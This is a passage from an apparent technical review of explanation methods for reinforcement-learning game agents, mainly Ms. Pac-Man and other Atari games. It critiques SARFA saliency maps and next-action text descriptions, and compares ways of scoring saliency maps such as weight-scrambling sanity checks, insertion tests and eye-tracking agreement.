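SARFA is designed to discard regions that change only how good the situation is, which is useful for explaining why the agent made one move and not another. For example, the score display in Ms. Pac-Man indicates how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide where to turn. Huber and colleagues report that the other maps they tested on this game frequently highlighted the display, whereas none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. In their tests without human judges, SARFA was also generally the best at capturing the choice of action, while other methods were better at capturing the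 value of the situation.

The same property can make SARFA miss the most important thing on the screen. Suppose ghosts are closing in on Ms. Pac-Man from both sides, and every move is about equally bad. Removing the ghosts would raise all the Q-values by roughly the same amount, so SARFA would not highlight the ghosts. A viewer might conclude that the agent hadn't detected the ghosts, even though they dominated its Q-values.

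Tunnelling in Breakout is a more realistic case. Greydanus and colleagues identified the tunnel from the critic's saliency map, whereas the actor's map came to highlight mainly the ball and paddle as training went on. SARFA explains only the choice of action, so its map would probably resemble the actor's and show little of the tunnel. Anyone using SARFA to study what an agent is working towards should also look at a value map.

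The map also omits objects that count against the chosen move if the program sets negative scores to zero. If the agent moves left despite a ghost on the left, removing that ghost makes "left" more attractive, so $\Delta p$ is negative. The signed score that Iyer and colleagues use would show the ghost as a "bad" object for the action.

Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that their perturbations only remove information, so SARFA cannot show that the absence of something mattered, such as an empty square in chess. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent might turn because an escape route is clear, but blurring an empty stretch of corridor would hardly change the image. They warn that a perturbation may create an impossible screen, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and that testing features one at a time ignores how they depend on each other.

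### How much the relevance term does

A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be like the black pawn in the chess example. Suppose the agent goes left because a ghost is approaching from the right. Removing the ghost raises the value of going right but doesn't change the value of going left. Under the definition of relevance, the ghost should then have low saliency, because it affects the value of an action the agent didn't choose.

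This is questionable as an account of why the agent went left, because people often explain a choice by what was wrong with the alternative. "There was a ghost on the right" is a good reason for going left. Puri and colleagues ask the narrower question of what makes the chosen move work.

The formula may not suppress the ghost in practice. If the Q-values are again (2, 1, 0) and blurring the ghost changes them to (2, 3, 0), the probability of "left" falls from 0.665 to 0.259, so $\Delta p\approx0.406$. Among the remaining actions, the share of "right" rises from 0.73 to 0.95, which gives $D_{KL}\approx0.17$ and $K\approx0.85$. The saliency is 0.55, higher than region A's 0.39. Without the relevance penalty ($K=1$), it would be 0.58.

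The penalty is small because $K$ measures only changes among the alternatives, and "right" was already the better of the two. $D_{KL}$ has to reach 1 before $K$ drops to one half. If an agent has only two actions, there is just one alternative, so $K$ is always 1 and the relevance term has no effect. The penalty grows when an alternative that looked very poor becomes the best one, as can easily happen in chess. In many Atari decisions the actions are closer in value, and SARFA may then measure little more than the drop in the chosen action's probability.

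### The scale of the Q-values matters

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the Q-values by the same constant, which leaves the best action unchanged but changes the SARFA saliency. If the Q-values in the region A example were ten times smaller, $\Delta p$ would be about 0.023 and the saliency would be about 0.045 instead of 0.39. If they were ten times larger, the saliency would be about 0.67.

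For a DQN, this means the brightness of a map depends partly on how the programmer scaled the rewards. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 0.04 between two actions in Seaquest. If blurring a patch reversed the order of two actions that far apart, the agent would change its move, yet the patch's saliency would be only about 0.04. Saliency can also be low when the gap is large. If blurring a patch cuts the gap between two actions from 10 to 5, the better action's probability stays above 0.99 and the patch scores only about 0.01.

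Rescaling each map to full brightness doesn't restore the differences that the softmax flattened. Dividing the Q-values by a suitable constant before the softmax could preserve them, but the constant would be another setting to tune.

### The Atari illustrations and the chess evidence

Puri and colleagues illustrated SARFA on the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. They took the trained agents and game frames from Greydanus and colleagues' published code, blurred the frames in the same way, and printed the SARFA maps next to maps made with the older formula. They judged that SARFA marks regions more precisely and that the older maps highlight several regions irrelevant to the action.

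Reusing published agents and frames was a fair way to compare the methods. However, the comparison is purely visual, and a more focused map isn't necessarily more accurate, since even a map that highlighted one arbitrary pixel would be extremely focused. Calling a region irrelevant requires knowing what the agent's move depended on, which nobody had established for Atari. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game agents and found that the explanations drawn from them are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. The SARFA illustrations are open to the same criticism.

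SARFA's definition uses Q-values, which the A3C Atari agents don't output, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced them. The actor's raw scores are the obvious candidate, in which case the softmax would give the agent's real action probabilities. With a DQN, the softmax gives probabilities that the agent doesn't use to pick its best action. The illustrations are therefore limited evidence about how SARFA behaves on the DQN agents in later Ms. Pac-Man studies.

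Most of the other evidence in *Explain Your Move* comes from chess:

| Claim about SARFA | Evidence | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Its maps are more focused than earlier ones | Example images | Chess, Go, three Atari games |
| It gives different maps for different actions | Maps for the top three moves in one position | Chess |
| It picks out the pieces that experts consider important | 100 puzzles marked by experts | Chess |
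| The harmonic mean is the best way to combine its two parts | The same 100 puzzles | Chess |
| Irrelevant changes don't upset it | The same puzzles with one piece removed | Chess |
| It helps people | 40 players solving puzzles | Chess |

The evidence from Go is a single position in which Black tries to rescue three stones. The older squared-change map highlighted almost every stone on the board, and the map by Iyer and colleagues highlighted only a few. SARFA highlighted the threatening white stones and the black stones around them.

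Puri and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of the formula to see whether they matter, on the 100 chess puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for finding it, and the researchers kept the majority verdict. They then measured how well each version of the score separated marked pieces from unmarked ones. The full formula reached an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time. It did better than $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, and the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two.

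Two of these alternatives, $K$ alone and the average of $K$ and $\Delta p$, were easy to beat because they give high scores to irrelevant pieces. A piece whose removal changes nothing has $K=1$ and $\Delta p=0$, so $K$ alone gives it the highest possible score and the average gives it 0.5. An influential piece with $\Delta p=0.4$ and $K=0.5$ would average only 0.45. The comparisons with $\Delta p$ alone, the geometric mean and the minimum are more informative, and they support the harmonic mean for chess.

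The chess results are weak evidence about Atari. An Atari agent often chooses between moves of nearly equal value, whereas a chess puzzle has one correct move. Removing a chess piece also deletes the whole object, while blurring part of an Atari frame may leave a Pac-Man ghost recognisable. Puri and colleagues ran their main chess experiments with Stockfish 10, which is not a reinforcement learning agent but a program that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with heuristics. And as Huber and colleagues point out, agreement with chess experts shows that a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

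The robustness test has the same limitation. The researchers removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked and, in a separate run, a piece that SARFA had rated as unimportant. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92 both times. A similar test on Atari could easily be run by changing the score display or erasing a distant object, but *Explain Your Move* doesn't include one.

Towers nevertheless credits SARFA with significantly more interpretable maps "across a wide array of environments", but notes that it still explains the sequential side of an agent's decisions poorly. *Explain Your Move* supports this claim of interpretability for Atari only with example images. Puri and colleagues caution that saliency maps give no direct insight into a model's general behaviour, so it is not too surprising that people shown SARFA maps later named a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal correctly only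 22.5% of the time.

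## Describing the agent's next action in words

Unlike a saliency map, an Optimal Action Description (OAD) states the agent's decision and leaves out everything that influenced it. Making one for a DQN takes four steps:

1. Run the observation through the network to get a Q-value for every action.
2. Find the position of the highest Q-value in the list, $a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$.
3. Look up the name of the action at that position.
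4. Put the name into a fixed sentence, such as "The agent will move left."

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Arcade Learning Environment numbers the nine actions from 0 in this order: do nothing, up, right, left, down and the four diagonals. If action 3 has the highest Q-value, the word in the sentence is "left". The numbering varies between games, so a programmer who uses the wrong list will get fluent but false sentences. Action 1, for example, is "up" in Ms. Pac-Man but "fire" in Breakout. Apart from the choice of list, the method has nothing to tune, and it needs only one pass through the network.

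Gyevnar and Towers proposed describing the agent's next action in words, partly because people often give explanations that others would call descriptions. Towers and colleagues credit them with the method and call it Optimal Action Description (OAD). The action is optimal only according to the agent's Q-values, so it may still be a poor move.

The participants' comments in Towers show that the descriptions used plain directions, such as "move right" and "move down". Several people complained that a wall blocked the way. The mismatch probably arose because the network chooses joystick positions, not movements. In the arcade Pac-Man games, pushing the joystick towards a wall does not change the character's course. If the Atari version works the same way, "left", "up" and "down" all have the same immediate result when the agent is travelling left along a corridor. Their Q-values would then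 be almost equal, and small errors in the network's estimates would determine which word the participant read. Towers proposes warning participants that some actions may be impossible. It might be better to run the game forward a few frames and describe where the character goes.

### A control for explanations that give reasons

The next-action description (OAD) is a good control because it is accurate and gives no reasons for the action. People who read it named the agent's goal correctly 28.7% of the time. Their errors didn't come from a false explanation, as errors with a saliency map might. If an explanation that adds reasons does no better, those reasons didn't help these readers with this task, even if they are true.

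A next-action description is easiest to compare with a richer explanation when the richer explanation also states the action. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, as Towers notes, only OAD stated the agent's next action. A SARFA map highlights the regions relevant to an action, but the viewer has to guess the action, so each group had information the other lacked. To measure what the map adds, a researcher could show every participant the action description and only half of them the map.

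To infer the agent's goal from its next action, the reader has to consider each possible goal and judge whether an agent pursuing it would make that move. This can be difficult. One participant wrote that moving in a direction that boxed the agent in looked like self-destruction, but that the agent could equally be hiding.

Towers and colleagues found some evidence that this effort helps people answer correctly. With OAD, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, whereas the other three methods showed no clear difference. But the p-value for OAD was 0.029, and a standard correction for running four such tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, so the difference may well be due to chance.

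OAD is also a useful control for ratings because it shows how highly people rate a clear sentence that explains nothing. Participants gave it 3.50 out of 5 for how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. The DSE videos scored 3.56, although they led to far more correct answers.

### Directions, game terms and near-ties

"Towards the ghost" is easier to picture than "right", but it also suggests a purpose. Suppose again that Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction, with dots and an energy pill on the left and a ghost approaching from the right, and that the agent's top-rated action is "left". All of these sentences are true:

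| Sentence | Goal it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent will move left. | None in particular |
| The agent will move towards the dots. | Eat Dots |
| The agent will move towards the energy pill. | Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts |
| The agent will move away from the ghost. | Survive |

The Q-values are the same in every row, so the purpose comes from whoever chose which object to mention. If that person knows the agent's goal, the wording may reveal it, and the sentence would then no longer be a control. A fixed rule, such as always naming the nearest object, would prevent this but would still push readers towards whichever goal involves that object. Joystick words avoid the problem, though they are sometimes awkward, as with "up-left" in a maze with no diagonal corridors.

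OAD also doesn't show how close the decision was. Q-values of 12.00 for "left" and 11.98 for "right" produce the same sentence as Q-values of 12 and 3. For the Seaquest agent that Wang, Schaul and colleagues examined, the average gap was about as small as in the first case. If two actions tie for the highest Q-value, typical code picks whichever comes first in the list. A reader may look for the purpose of such a move when there was little reason to choose it over the alternative.

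A researcher could add a ranking to the description, for instance "left, with right almost as good". But printing the Q-values would spoil the Ms. Pac-Man test. The Lose a Life agent receives only negative rewards, so its Q-values should be negative, while those of the other three agents should be positive. Participants could recognise Lose a Life from the minus sign without understanding the decision. Giving only the differences in Q-value between actions would remove this clue, but participants might still infer something about the reward function from their size.

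### Rules that supply the reason

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, a different team from the one behind the duelling network, wrote rules that produce reasons for a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves. They start from object saliency scores like those of Iyer and colleagues. The rules then work roughly as follows:

1. Consider only objects near Ms. Pac-Man.
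2. Keep an object only if removing it has the expected effect. Removing food should lower the Q-value, and removing a dangerous ghost should raise it.
3. Keep the most influential of these objects, with at most four in the sentence.
4. Check whether the move is what a player would expect for each object, which means approaching food and avoiding ghosts.
5. Give the objects that fit the move as the reason. If the move goes against others, mention those as the result, as in "moving left to avoid the ghost, leaving the dots behind".
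6. If no object fits the move, produce no sentence.

The agent's Q-values help determine which objects appear in the sentence, so the stated reason depends partly on the agent. But "to avoid" and "to eat" come from the programmers' knowledge of the game.

The rules would produce very misleading explanations for an agent with an unusual goal. Suppose a Lose a Life agent moves right towards a ghost, and the Q-value of "right" is −1. Without the ghost it would be −20, because the agent would have to wait longer to die. The rules keep a ghost only if removing it raises the Q-value, so they discard this one. If there is also a cherry on the right, and removing it lowers the Q-value by 0.1, the rules keep the cherry. The sentence would then give eating the cherry as the reason for the move, although the ghost had 190 times as much influence on the Q-value. Someone debugging the agent would wrongly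 conclude that it was playing normally.

Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the sentences. It receives five recent frames, five maps of Ms. Pac-Man's position and the saliency of each type of object, and learns to reproduce the sentences from the rules. They wanted it to handle situations the rules don't cover, but it has no reference sentences for those situations, and its training rewards imitating the rules, not agreeing with the agent. The network may therefore write a fluent sentence where it would be more useful to give none, as the rules do.

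People rated the sentences as slightly more appropriate explanations of a move than saliency maps. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rule-based sentences scored 5.11 against 4.89 for the maps, and the learned sentences scored 5.08 against 4.93. Raters saw each sentence alongside the screenshot and the map, so the comparison was between a map with text and a map alone. Nobody rated a sentence that stated only the action, so it is unclear whether the small gain came from the reasons or just from having words.

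Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, which Wang and colleagues cite as a way for robots to describe their policies, gives the conditions for an action instead of its purpose. A programmer supplies yes-or-no descriptions of situations, and the method looks for a short combination that covers the situations in which the robot takes a certain action. A Ms. Pac-Man version might produce "The agent moves left when a ghost is close on the right." A researcher can check this against recorded play by counting exceptions. But even if the rule fits the record, the ghost isn't necessarily the cause of the behaviour, since the agent might be moving towards dots on the left that tend to be there when a ghost is on the right.

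### A reason tested against the bare action

The best direct comparison between stating an action with a reason and stating it without one comes from outside Atari. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a green square in a simple grid world while avoiding dangerous objects. They also trained two networks, one to estimate the influence of the goal and the other to estimate the influence of the dangers. When someone asks why the agent didn't take another route, the system compares the two routes and fills in a template. A typical explanation is that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and "going up feels safer". In the template, "feels safer" means that the average influence of danger is lower.

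In the user study, 81 people predicted which of two routes the agent would take in three episodes. After each prediction they saw the right answer, for example "The agent chose to go up." One group saw only this answer, a condition very similar to OAD. The other groups also saw a reason, a map of the agent's estimated values, or the average Q-value of each route. The researchers set up the first episode so that everyone guessed wrong, and counted correct predictions in the other two.

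| What people saw | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Action only | 55% |
| Action and value map | 63% |
| Action and average Q-values | 67% |
| Action and reason | 86% |

Adding the reason did significantly better than giving the action alone. Its lead over the other two additions was not statistically significant, which isn't surprising with about 20 people per group. Adding Q-values did only slightly better than the action alone (14 of 21 people against 11 of 20), which gives little support for adding numbers to an OAD.

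People who saw only the action still did much better than the 25% expected from guessing both routes. A bare action is more informative as one of a series than on its own, and these participants got feedback about the same agent after every episode. Many said they relied on its earlier behaviour. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants got no feedback, and the agent's goal could change with every question.

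Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested whether the estimates behind their reasons matched the agent's behavior. The two extra networks' combined estimates predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strongest. This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues offer, but it covers the estimates used to produce the sentences rather than each sentence. The extra networks also have to train alongside the agent, so a researcher can't simply add them to an already trained Atari agent.

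### Language models as narrators

Large language models can write reasons without templates. An older approach, rationale generation, trains a model on people's explanations of what they would do in the agent's place. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that these rationales need not be faithful to the agent. A language model that sees only the screen and the chosen action has the same weakness, because it can give a sensible human reason for almost any move.

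Giving the language model data from inside the agent helps, but its description can still include details the data doesn't support. For TRD Summarisation, Towers had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, turn a Ms. Pac-Man agent's expected rewards into a sentence. The prompt listed dots, energy pills and ghosts as possible sources of reward, but its example answers mentioned only dots. The summaries predicted when the agent would eat dots, although the numbers didn't distinguish between the three sources. For one Space Invaders screen, three versions of the prompt with the same list of numbers produced summaries that placed the next reward one, two and three steps away. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, but a researcher should compare the sentence with the numbers before showing it to participants.

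Belouadah (2025) scores language-model explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents for soundness, meaning logical consistency, and for fidelity, meaning agreement with feature attribution. People gave the scores first, then a language model did, and the two agreed strongly, so scoring can rely less on people. However, agreement with a saliency map shows that an explanation is faithful only if the map itself is faithful.

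A more direct check is to change what the stated reason mentions. If the stated reason for moving left is a ghost on the right, the researcher can erase the ghost from all four stacked frames and rerun the network. If "left" still leads the other actions by the same margin, the ghost probably wasn't the reason, unless something else on the screen, such as a second ghost, would have produced the same move by itself.

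## Scoring saliency maps without human judges

Researchers can check one stated reason for one move by erasing a ghost and rerunning the network. To score a whole saliency method, they need a procedure they can repeat on thousands of screens. They have four such procedures: scrambling the agent's weights, uncovering or hiding pixels in the order the map ranks them, comparing the map with where people look, and changing the game.

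### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map should reflect what the network has learned. If researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers, the agent's decisions become meaningless and the map should change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this *sanity check* for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some gradient-based maps depended only weakly on the weights. Such a map may mostly reflect the image, for instance by tracing the edges of objects.

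Huber and colleagues were the first, as far as they know, to run the check on several perturbation-based methods. They tested SARFA and the blurred-patch map of Greydanus and colleagues, along with three methods from image classification:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a plain square across the screen and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- RISE covers the screen with many random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
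- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the patches left visible.

For each of 1,000 screens per game, the researchers made a saliency map for the trained agent. They then randomised the agent's layers cumulatively, from the output layer back to the first convolutional layer, and made a new map after each step. They compared each new map with the original on three measures: the rank correlation of the pixel values, structural similarity, and the correlation between the edges in the two maps. Pairs of pure noise images averaged below 0.04 on all three.

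Most of the methods passed. The exception was the blurred-patch map, which changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer influences the decision most directly. Huber and colleagues found that blacking out the patches instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value made the map depend far more on the weights. The problem was therefore the formula rather than the blur, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of summing the changes in all the outputs.

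A short calculation suggests why the formula behaves this way. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring a patch causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the weights from that layer to the $N$ outputs. The patch's saliency is $\frac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected saliency is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right]=\tfrac12N\sigma^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

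Even with a randomised output layer, the map still shows how strongly each patch disturbs the hidden layer, which has not yet been randomised. A score based on one action uses a single row of $W$ and keeps the sign of the change, so it varies much more with the particular weights.

LIME also had one suspicious result, a very high correlation between edges before and after the randomisation. This is probably harmless, because LIME uses the same patches both times, so the borders between patches stay in the same places whatever the weights are.

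Passing a sanity check is weak evidence that a saliency method works. A method that marked the least important pixels on every screen would also pass, because those pixels would change with the network's weights. Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that don't work at all.

### Uncovering and hiding pixels

*Insertion* starts from a completely covered screen and uncovers the pixels from most to least salient. At each step the researcher runs the network and records its output for the action the agent chose on the full screen. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, this output should rise early. The score is the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

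Suppose two saliency maps rank the pixels of the same Ms. Pac-Man screen, and the agent moves left. The table shows the agent's output for "left" as a fraction of its value on the full screen.

| Pixels uncovered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Map B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives map A an area of $0.2\times(0.05+0.60+0.80+0.90+0.95+0.50)=0.76$ and map B an area of 0.42. Both curves start and end at the same values, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the pixels.

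*Deletion* starts from the full screen and hides the most salient pixels first, so a smaller area is better. The two scores can disagree when objects are redundant. If either of two energy pills is enough to make the agent go left, a map that marks only one of them scores well on insertion, because the output rises as soon as that pill appears, but badly on deletion, because the output stays high until both pills are hidden.

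Insertion and deletion tests also require choosing what to cover the pixels with and which output to record. Huber and colleagues ran the insertion test with two covers, black and random noise. They left out deletion because it is too similar to the way perturbation-based maps are made.

The choice of output matters because a Q-value also reflects how good the situation is. Suppose a half-covered screen gives Q-values of 4 for "left" and 3 for "right", and uncovering the score display raises them to 9 and 8. The Q-value of "left" has more than doubled, but its lead over "right" is still 1. A map that ranks the display highly therefore gains on the insertion metric when the output is the Q-value, but not when it is the advantage. Huber and colleagues recorded both, dividing each Q-value by its value on the full screen.

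Each game has four tests, one for each combination of the two outputs and two covers. The table gives the average scores over 1,000 screens, with the best in each row in bold. It includes only the best of three versions of LIME, which gives LIME a slight advantage. The last column gives the scores for maps with random values.

| Game, output and cover | Occlusion | Greydanus map | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
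|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value, black | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man, Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | **1.10** | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |
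| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| Breakout, Q-value, noise | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | **−0.48** | −2.21 |
| Breakout, advantage, noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | **0.85** | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, black | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, noise | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | **0.92** | 0.75 | 0.88 |
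| Frostbite, advantage, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | **0.40** |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, noise | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | **−0.39** | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | **0.89** |

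No method is best in every case. With a black cover, SARFA is best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME does better. For the Q-value, either Occlusion Sensitivity or LIME is best, depending on the game. With a noise cover, RISE is usually best for the Q-value, and all the results for the advantage are poor.

Huber and colleagues draw two factors from this that should guide the choice of method. One is whether the researcher wants to explain the value of the situation or the preference for an action. The other is the kind of perturbation, because the methods did well when the test covered pixels in much the same way as the method itself. The versions of Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA in the table both black out their patches. When Huber and colleagues replaced the black with grey for Occlusion Sensitivity and with blur for SARFA, the scores on Pac-Man moved a long way:

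| Method and output | Black cover | Noise cover |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches, Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| SARFA with black patches, advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred patches, advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |

So a researcher who runs SARFA on Atari with its usual blur isn't running the version that did so well with a black cover.

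Some of the scores are hard to interpret as measures of fidelity. The normalised Q-value is 1 once the whole screen is visible, so an average of 5.65 in Frostbite means the agent rated many partly covered screens far above the real one. One possible reason is that Occlusion Sensitivity ranks pixels by how much hiding them *lowers* the Q-value. Insertion then uncovers promising objects first and threats last, so the agent may overrate a screen that shows pills but no ghosts. Insertion with the squared Greydanus scores uncovers threats early, so that map may score lower on the Q-value tests for marking a ghost that did influence the agent. Another possible reason is that the network's outputs are erratic on half-black screens.

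In the noise tests of the advantage, random maps for Frostbite and Space Invaders scored higher than every real method in the table. The gap between the random map and LIME in Space Invaders was 0.02. The standard deviation was 4.2, so the standard error would be about 0.13 even if the 1,000 screens were independent. This test is too imprecise to rank the methods or to show that they are all useless.

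### A mask trained for the test

Zuo and colleagues also use insertion and deletion, but they record only the probability that a PPO agent gives to its chosen action, not the value of the situation. They add a simpler measure, here called agreement, in which they multiply the screen by the map, fill the dark parts with a background colour, and check whether the agent still picks the same action. Two further measures concern only the map. *Sensitivity* is how fast the map changes when the screen changes slightly, and *sparseness* is how unevenly the saliency is spread over the pixels.

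Their results for Ms. Pac-Man, in per cent, were:

| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | Sensitivity (lower) | Sparseness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 84.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 9.1 | 96.6 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 26.2 | 45.7 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Greydanus map | 46.1 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 0.17 | 57.4 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 0.13 | 66.5 |
| Explainer | 97.6 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 0.22 | 81.2 |
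| VisionMask | 98.7 | 17.0 | 62.8 | 0.20 | 89.5 |

VisionMask, the paper's own method, also came first on agreement, deletion and insertion in Enduro and Seaquest. Its lead over SARFA varied widely by measure. In Enduro, for instance, agreement was 98.7% for VisionMask and 27.9% for SARFA, while their deletion scores were 32.9 and 33.3.

Agreement is the least convincing of these measures. A map that marks every pixel at full strength leaves the screen unchanged and scores 100%. RISE is close to this, with 92.6% agreement and almost no sparseness, and Zuo and colleagues say that its maps contain little information. SARFA has the opposite problem. Its values were never meant to be multiplied with the screen, and they can be small even for a patch that determines the agent's move, which leaves the agent with a nearly blank picture.

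VisionMask is a network trained to mark pixels so that the agent picks the right action when it sees only those pixels and has no preference when it sees only the rest. This goal is very close to what agreement, insertion and deletion measure. Zuo and colleagues scored VisionMask on screens held back from training, so it hadn't memorised the answers, but Greydanus and SARFA maps were not trained towards this goal at all. The mask network may also learn which pixels would make the agent move left on a mostly empty screen, which need not be the ones that made it move left on the real screen.

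Despite its low agreement, SARFA came second on deletion in all three Atari games, behind only VisionMask. It came fourth or fifth of six on insertion. This makes sense because SARFA hides one patch while leaving the rest of the screen visible, much like the start of a deletion test, and never tests a patch on an otherwise empty screen.

The two sets of results conflict on Ms. Pac-Man. In the insertion test that Huber and colleagues ran with the advantage and a black cover, SARFA scored 1.70, well above LIME (0.94) and RISE (0.21). In Zuo and colleagues' test, it scored far below both. The two tests used different agents, outputs and covers. Huber and colleagues also searched for good settings, while Zuo and colleagues used the original published implementation of SARFA. Nobody has isolated the effects of these differences, but a paper that reports beating SARFA on insertion shows rather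 little unless it also states how SARFA covered its patches and how the test covered the screen.

Zuo and colleagues' own ablation on Super Mario Bros shows the same dependence. When they filled the hidden pixels with the background colour, VisionMask scored 67.5 on insertion and 20.4 on deletion. With black, it scored worse on insertion (51.7) and better on deletion (16.8).

### Comparing maps with where people look

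Human eye movements are a convenient standard for scoring saliency maps because they don't require altered screens. The Atari-HEAD dataset contains eye-tracking data from 44 hours of people playing 16 Atari games. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) used this dataset to score maps in five games.

These maps come from an attention module inside the agent, which learns during training how much weight to give each part of the screen. The "free lunch" is that the agent played about as well with the module as without it, at least in the version called Sparse FLS. A second version, Dense FLS, gave sharper maps but played worse in most games. Nikulin and colleagues compared these with two earlier attention designs, DAQN and RS-PPO, using three measures:

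- *Normalised scanpath saliency* rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the pixels people looked at. Chance is 0.
- *Shuffled AUC* is the probability that a pixel people looked at is brighter than a pixel they looked at in some other frame. Chance is 0.5. Because the comparison pixels are also real fixations, a map can't score well just by highlighting the middle of the screen.
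- *KL divergence* measures how far the map departs from a blurred picture of the fixations, so lower is better.

No design was best overall, and some did worse than random in certain games, although Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all of them beat random. Dense FLS had a scanpath saliency of −0.136 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.230 in Space Invaders, and Sparse FLS had a shuffled AUC of 0.453 in Seaquest. In Ms. Pac-Man, the scores were also only loosely related to each other and to good play. "Pooled" in the table means that the network adds up its features over the whole screen, which saves memory.

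| Agent | Game score | Scanpath saliency | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 3,111 | 0.881 | 0.604 |
| RS-PPO | 3,943 | 0.943 | 0.629 |
| Sparse FLS | 5,421 | 0.631 | 0.520 |
| Sparse FLS, pooled | 4,317 | 0.621 | 0.524 |
| Dense FLS, pooled | 4,977 | −0.136 | 0.610 |

The best player has the lowest shuffled AUC, barely above chance. Dense FLS is below chance on one measure and second best on the other.

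Later work found a closer link between gaze and skill. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Guo and colleagues made perturbation-based maps of PPO agents at different stages of training. The maps gradually became more like human gaze, and greater similarity was associated with better performance. This finding is about what agents learn, and it assumes that the maps are accurate.

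Agreement with people can't establish that accuracy. If an agent relies on something that players ignore, a faithful map will mark it and score lower. A network trained to predict human gaze from the screen, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built in 2018, would probably score highest. But its maps would be the same for every agent, including one with random weights, so it would fail the sanity check.

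Eye tracking is also an imperfect record of what people use, since a player can look at Ms. Pac-Man and notice a ghost in the corner of their eye. The network has no gaze because it receives the whole frame at once.

### Changing the game

The remaining procedure tests the conclusion someone draws from a map. For example, if someone concludes that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a researcher can move the tunnel and see how the agent responds.

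Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims equated a bright region with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with an additional experiment.

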